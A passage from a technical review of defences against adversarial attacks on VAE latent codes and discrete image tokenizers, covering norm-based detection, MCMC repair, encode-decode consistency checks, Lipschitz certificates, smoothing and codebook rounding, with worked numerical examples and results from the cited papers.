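| 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

A calculation by Creswell and colleagues suggests that attacks that change few entries are easier to detect, because they have to move each entry further. The researchers had expected the opposite. They think only attacks learned with the Euclidean penalty, which spreads the change over many entries, are likely to escape this check. Their VAE gave the KL term a weight of only 0.1, so its codes may not have followed the assumed Gaussian closely.

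Checking the squared length of the whole code misses small changes, as it did with 128 entries. For 200 standard Gaussian entries, the squared length averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20, and a change of length 1 chosen independently of the code adds only 1 on average. Raising the average by two standard deviations takes a change of length 6.3, nearly half the typical length of a code. An attacker who can read the code can also choose a change that leaves its length unchanged.

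Even if the receiver knew the direction of the attack, the best test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only 9% of attacked codes. This test would measure the code's component along that direction, which is standard Gaussian for unaltered codes and shifted by 1 for attacked ones. If unaltered codes fill the latent space less evenly than a Gaussian, a test based on their actual distribution could do better.

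An attack is easier to detect if it reuses one offset. Suppose an attacker adds the same change of length 1 to 100 codes. The receiver averages the codes and multiplies the squared length of the average by 100. For unaltered codes the result again has mean 200 and standard deviation 20, but the offset adds 100, or five standard deviations. This check would work less well against LatentPoison, which adds its offset to unsmiling faces and subtracts it from smiling ones, so the changes can cancel in the average.

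Creswell and colleagues also suggest flagging a decoded image when a classifier is unsure about it. Their attack would often evade this check, because the classifier was generally at least as confident about attacked faces as about ordinary reconstructions.

### Moving a suspect code to a likelier place

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, try to repair the code instead of rejecting it. They defend against input attacks. The altered picture, xₐ, still looks almost like the original, so a code that decodes to something similar should lie near the original's code. They therefore look for codes with a low energy:

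U(z) = −ln p(xₐ|z) − ln p(z)

The first term is low when the decoder reproduces the received picture, and the second is low when the code is likely under the prior. Suppose the code is a single number z, the decoder outputs 5z, and the output variance is 1. The original picture is 5, the altered one is 5.1, and the attack makes the encoder output a code of −1. Leaving out constants, the energy at that code is (5.1 + 5)²/2 + 1/2 = 51.5. The minimum energy is 0.5, at z = 0.98, which is close to the original code of 1.

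Kuzina and colleagues search with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the code as a ball on a landscape whose height is U:

1. Start at the encoder's code and give the ball a random push.
2. Follow its motion for a fixed number of small steps, using the gradient of U.
3. Accept the new position with a probability that depends on how much the total energy (height plus motion) has changed. Any rise makes acceptance less likely.
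4. Repeat, then decode the final code.

The random pushes let the method explore a region of likely codes instead of stopping at a single best one. In theory, running it long enough removes the encoder's initial mistake. The remaining error depends on how much the attack changed the true posterior and how well the encoder's Gaussian fits the true posterior for the unattacked picture.

The table shows the MS-SSIM between the decoder's outputs for clean and attacked images, where higher is better. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1 or 0.2 of the brightness range.

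| Dataset | Limit 0.1, no repair | Limit 0.1, repair | Limit 0.2, no repair | Limit 0.2, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

The repair needs no retraining, and Kuzina and colleagues write that it doesn't reduce performance on unattacked inputs. This is true of reconstruction, where the squared error on MNIST fell from 578.7 to 478.1. But a classifier that reads the code lost accuracy on clean images, from 90% to 76% on MNIST and from 100% to 42% for the digits in coloured MNIST. The main tests assume an attacker who ignores the repair. Kuzina and colleagues found attacks that take it into account much harder to construct, though the later GRILL attack damaged most of the repaired models more than older attacks had.

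A receiver who holds only the code can't use this method directly, because the energy depends on the picture xₐ. Without the first term, the search would draw codes from the prior and produce unrelated pictures. Substituting the decoded picture for xₐ wouldn't help either, since the tampered code already decodes to exactly that picture.

The receiver could instead treat the tampered code as a noisy copy of the original and combine it with the known distribution of codes. If that distribution is a standard Gaussian, the estimate is the received code shrunk slightly towards zero. For a change of length 0.5 spread over 128 entries, the code shrinks by only 0.2%, which undoes almost none of the damage. Clustered codes are easier to repair. The earlier example had clusters at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the receiver gets 0.5 and assumes noise with a standard deviation of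 0.5, there is a 98% probability that the original came from the cluster at 1, and the best estimate within that cluster is 0.98. The gap between clusters, usually considered a weakness in a latent space, helps the receiver here. This is only a calculation, and an attacker who moved the code past the midpoint between the clusters would make the receiver restore the wrong picture.

A decoder might also correct some errors itself. *RAC* attributes its tolerance of noisy codes partly to decoding in several steps, each of which can correct deviations left by earlier steps. However, it tested only random noise.

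### Decoding and encoding again

A receiver who also has the encoder can decode the code, encode the resulting picture and compare the two codes. A large difference would suggest tampering. The check depends on unaltered codes returning to where they started, but Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) found in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that an ordinary VAE doesn't ensure this. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured MNIST digit, the picture drifted away from the original, so the check could raise many false alarms with an ordinary VAE.

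Their model, the AVAE, learns to be consistent. During training it decodes a code z, encodes the result as z′, and adds a penalty of

‖z′ − ρz‖² / 2(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.975, the value used on coloured MNIST, this term is about ten times the squared distance between z′ and 0.975z. Another term keeps the posterior for the decoded picture from becoming too narrow. These added terms train only the encoder.

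Cemgil and colleagues designed the AVAE's encoder to resist altered inputs and tested it with classifiers that take the code as input. On coloured MNIST, pixel changes of up to 0.1 lowered digit accuracy to 5.8% for an ordinary VAE but only to 88.1% for the AVAE. On CelebA, accuracy under attack was still 85.2% for "bald" but fell from 77.7% to 3.6% for "smiling". Few of the celebrities are bald, so a classifier can score well on that label by nearly always predicting "not bald".

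The AVAE took 1.5 times as long to train on coloured MNIST, and its FID rose from 12.44 to 15.46. Kuzina and colleagues suspect an error in the published FID and squared-error figures, because their own VAE had an FID of 2.1 on the same dataset. A version that retrains only the encoder of a finished VAE leaves the decoder's FID unchanged. This version could add a consistency check to an existing decoder, but every tampered code would still decode to the same picture as before.

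If the encoder and decoder were perfectly consistent, the check would miss every tampered code, because each would return to itself. A smile added by LatentPoison, for example, decodes to a smiling face, which the encoder should map back to the smiling code. The check is more likely to catch codes that decode to nonsense. If many codes decode to the same black square, the encoder can return only one of them, and the others fail the check. An attacker who knows about the check can also add the distance between z and z′ to the loss and search for a damaging code that passes.

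The comparison also has to allow for entries that don't affect the decoder's output. The picture contains no information about them, so the encoder can't recover their values. Dividing each difference by the posterior's σ gives these entries less weight.

### A limit on the decoder's slope

Detection and repair can fail against an attack that their designers didn't foresee. A Lipschitz bound gives a guarantee against every change within a budget. If the decoder's slope is at most L everywhere, then

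‖dec(z + δ) − dec(z)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

If L = 5 and the code changes by 0.5, the image changes by at most 2.5. A change of 2.5 is equivalent to switching about six pixels from black to white, or changing every pixel of an MNIST image by about 0.09 of the brightness range.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with such bounds, explains how to calculate L. As in spectral normalisation, each linear layer's limit is its largest singular value. The product of these limits bounds the whole network, since common activation functions such as ReLU don't increase it. For an ordinary trained network, this bound is usually far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. Developers therefore control the layers during training.

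Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, did this for a VAE. They repeatedly adjust each weight matrix W by

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

which pushes all its singular values towards 1. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four rounds. To allow a total slope of 5 over three layers, they then multiply each layer's output by the cube root of 5. Their activation function sorts small groups of values, so it doesn't increase distances.

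They bound the encoder as well, because their certificates concern input attacks. If the encoder's slope is at most b, the decoder's is at most a, and the list of posterior standard deviations has a fixed length s, one of their bounds is

margin ≥ √((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4s²) / b

If a change to the input is smaller than this margin, the output stays within r of its unattacked value with a probability greater than p. Their MNIST tests used r = 8, p = 0.5 and s = 0.1, which give a margin of 0.22 when both slopes are at most 5, and 0.05 when both are at most 10.

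These guarantees are weak. A margin of 0.22 allows each of the 784 pixels to change by only about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. The permitted damage is also large, since erasing a typical MNIST digit moves the picture by about 9, only slightly more than r. Under attack, the models tolerated larger input changes than the certificates guaranteed, and the bounded VAEs were more robust on average than a standard one.

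The decoder's part of the guarantee also covers latent attacks, and it involves no probabilities. If the decoder's slope is at most 5, an attacker must change the code by at least 1.6 to move the picture by 8. With a Euclidean budget of 1, the largest that Lu and Chen used on MNIST, an attacker could move the picture by at most 5 and couldn't turn a typical digit completely black.

The bound reduces image quality. If two pictures are 10 apart and their codes are 2 apart, a decoder with a slope below 5 can't reproduce both exactly. Barrett and colleagues found slopes between about 5 and 10 useful. Reconstruction suffered too much below that range, and models above it were about as robust as a standard VAE.

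Training spread the codes more widely than the prior does, which partly bypassed the limit. This weakens the guarantee when the budget is measured in units of code spread. A larger weight on the KL term reduced the spreading. Barrett and colleagues tested only small, fully connected networks with ten-entry codes in most of their experiments.

Larger decoders are harder to bound. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers, which many current image models use, have no finite limit on their slope. Errors in the calculation can also invalidate a certificate. A common method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too low a value and makes the network appear safer than it is. In one demonstration, a flawed program certified an MNIST classifier as robust on 98.42% of test images, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded.

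Smoothing offers a guarantee for any decoder, including one with attention. The receiver adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to the code many times, decodes each copy and averages the pictures. Brau and colleagues give a theorem for functions with values between 0 and 1, which applies to the brightness of a pixel. If v is the averaged brightness, a change δ in the code can change Φ⁻¹(v) by at most ‖δ‖/τ. With τ = 0.5 and a change of length 0.5, a pixel of brightness 0.5 can rise to at most 0.84. With τ = 0.1, the limit is so close to 1 that the guarantee is useless. Useful protection requires many decoder passes and enough noise to blur the picture. The guarantee is also statistical, because the receiver estimates the average from a finite number of copies.

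Most of the certified networks that Brau and colleagues describe are classifiers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) certifies a classifier that reads latent codes. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to the codes and calculates a distance within which a code can move without changing the predicted label. Moving a code within that distance could still make a decoder produce a very different picture.

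### Codes chosen from a fixed set

A discrete autoencoder, or tokenizer, replaces each vector from its encoder with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. If a receiver gets the vectors over a noisy link, it can round them in the same way. When neighbouring entries are 1 apart, rounding removes any change shorter than 0.5, but a slightly larger change can select another entry.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, showed that input attacks easily cross these boundaries. They changed the picture to move the encoder's unrounded vectors as far as possible. TiTok's decoded pictures were the most distorted, while the subjects in FlexTok's were still recognisable. In a separate test, they attacked a complete classifier built on the tokenizer UniTok. Its accuracy on Imagenette, a small set of photographs, fell from 99.2% to 0% when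 each pixel could change by up to 2 of 255 levels. Adversarial training of the encoder alone restored accuracy under attack to 92.1% in the best case, with no loss on clean images.

Attackers can work around rounding's lack of a useful gradient. Bhagwatkar and colleagues calculated gradients as if the rounding step weren't there. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) also tests attacks that substitute a smooth function for such a step, and notes that robustness researchers have almost entirely ignored rounding.

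If the sender transmits the entries' codebook numbers instead of the vectors, a latent attacker can replace any entry with any other, and rounding offers no protection. With 32 entries and a codebook of 4,096, there are 131,040 ways to change a single entry, so the attacker can try them all without gradients. But because these numbers are digital, a cryptographic tag would reveal the change.
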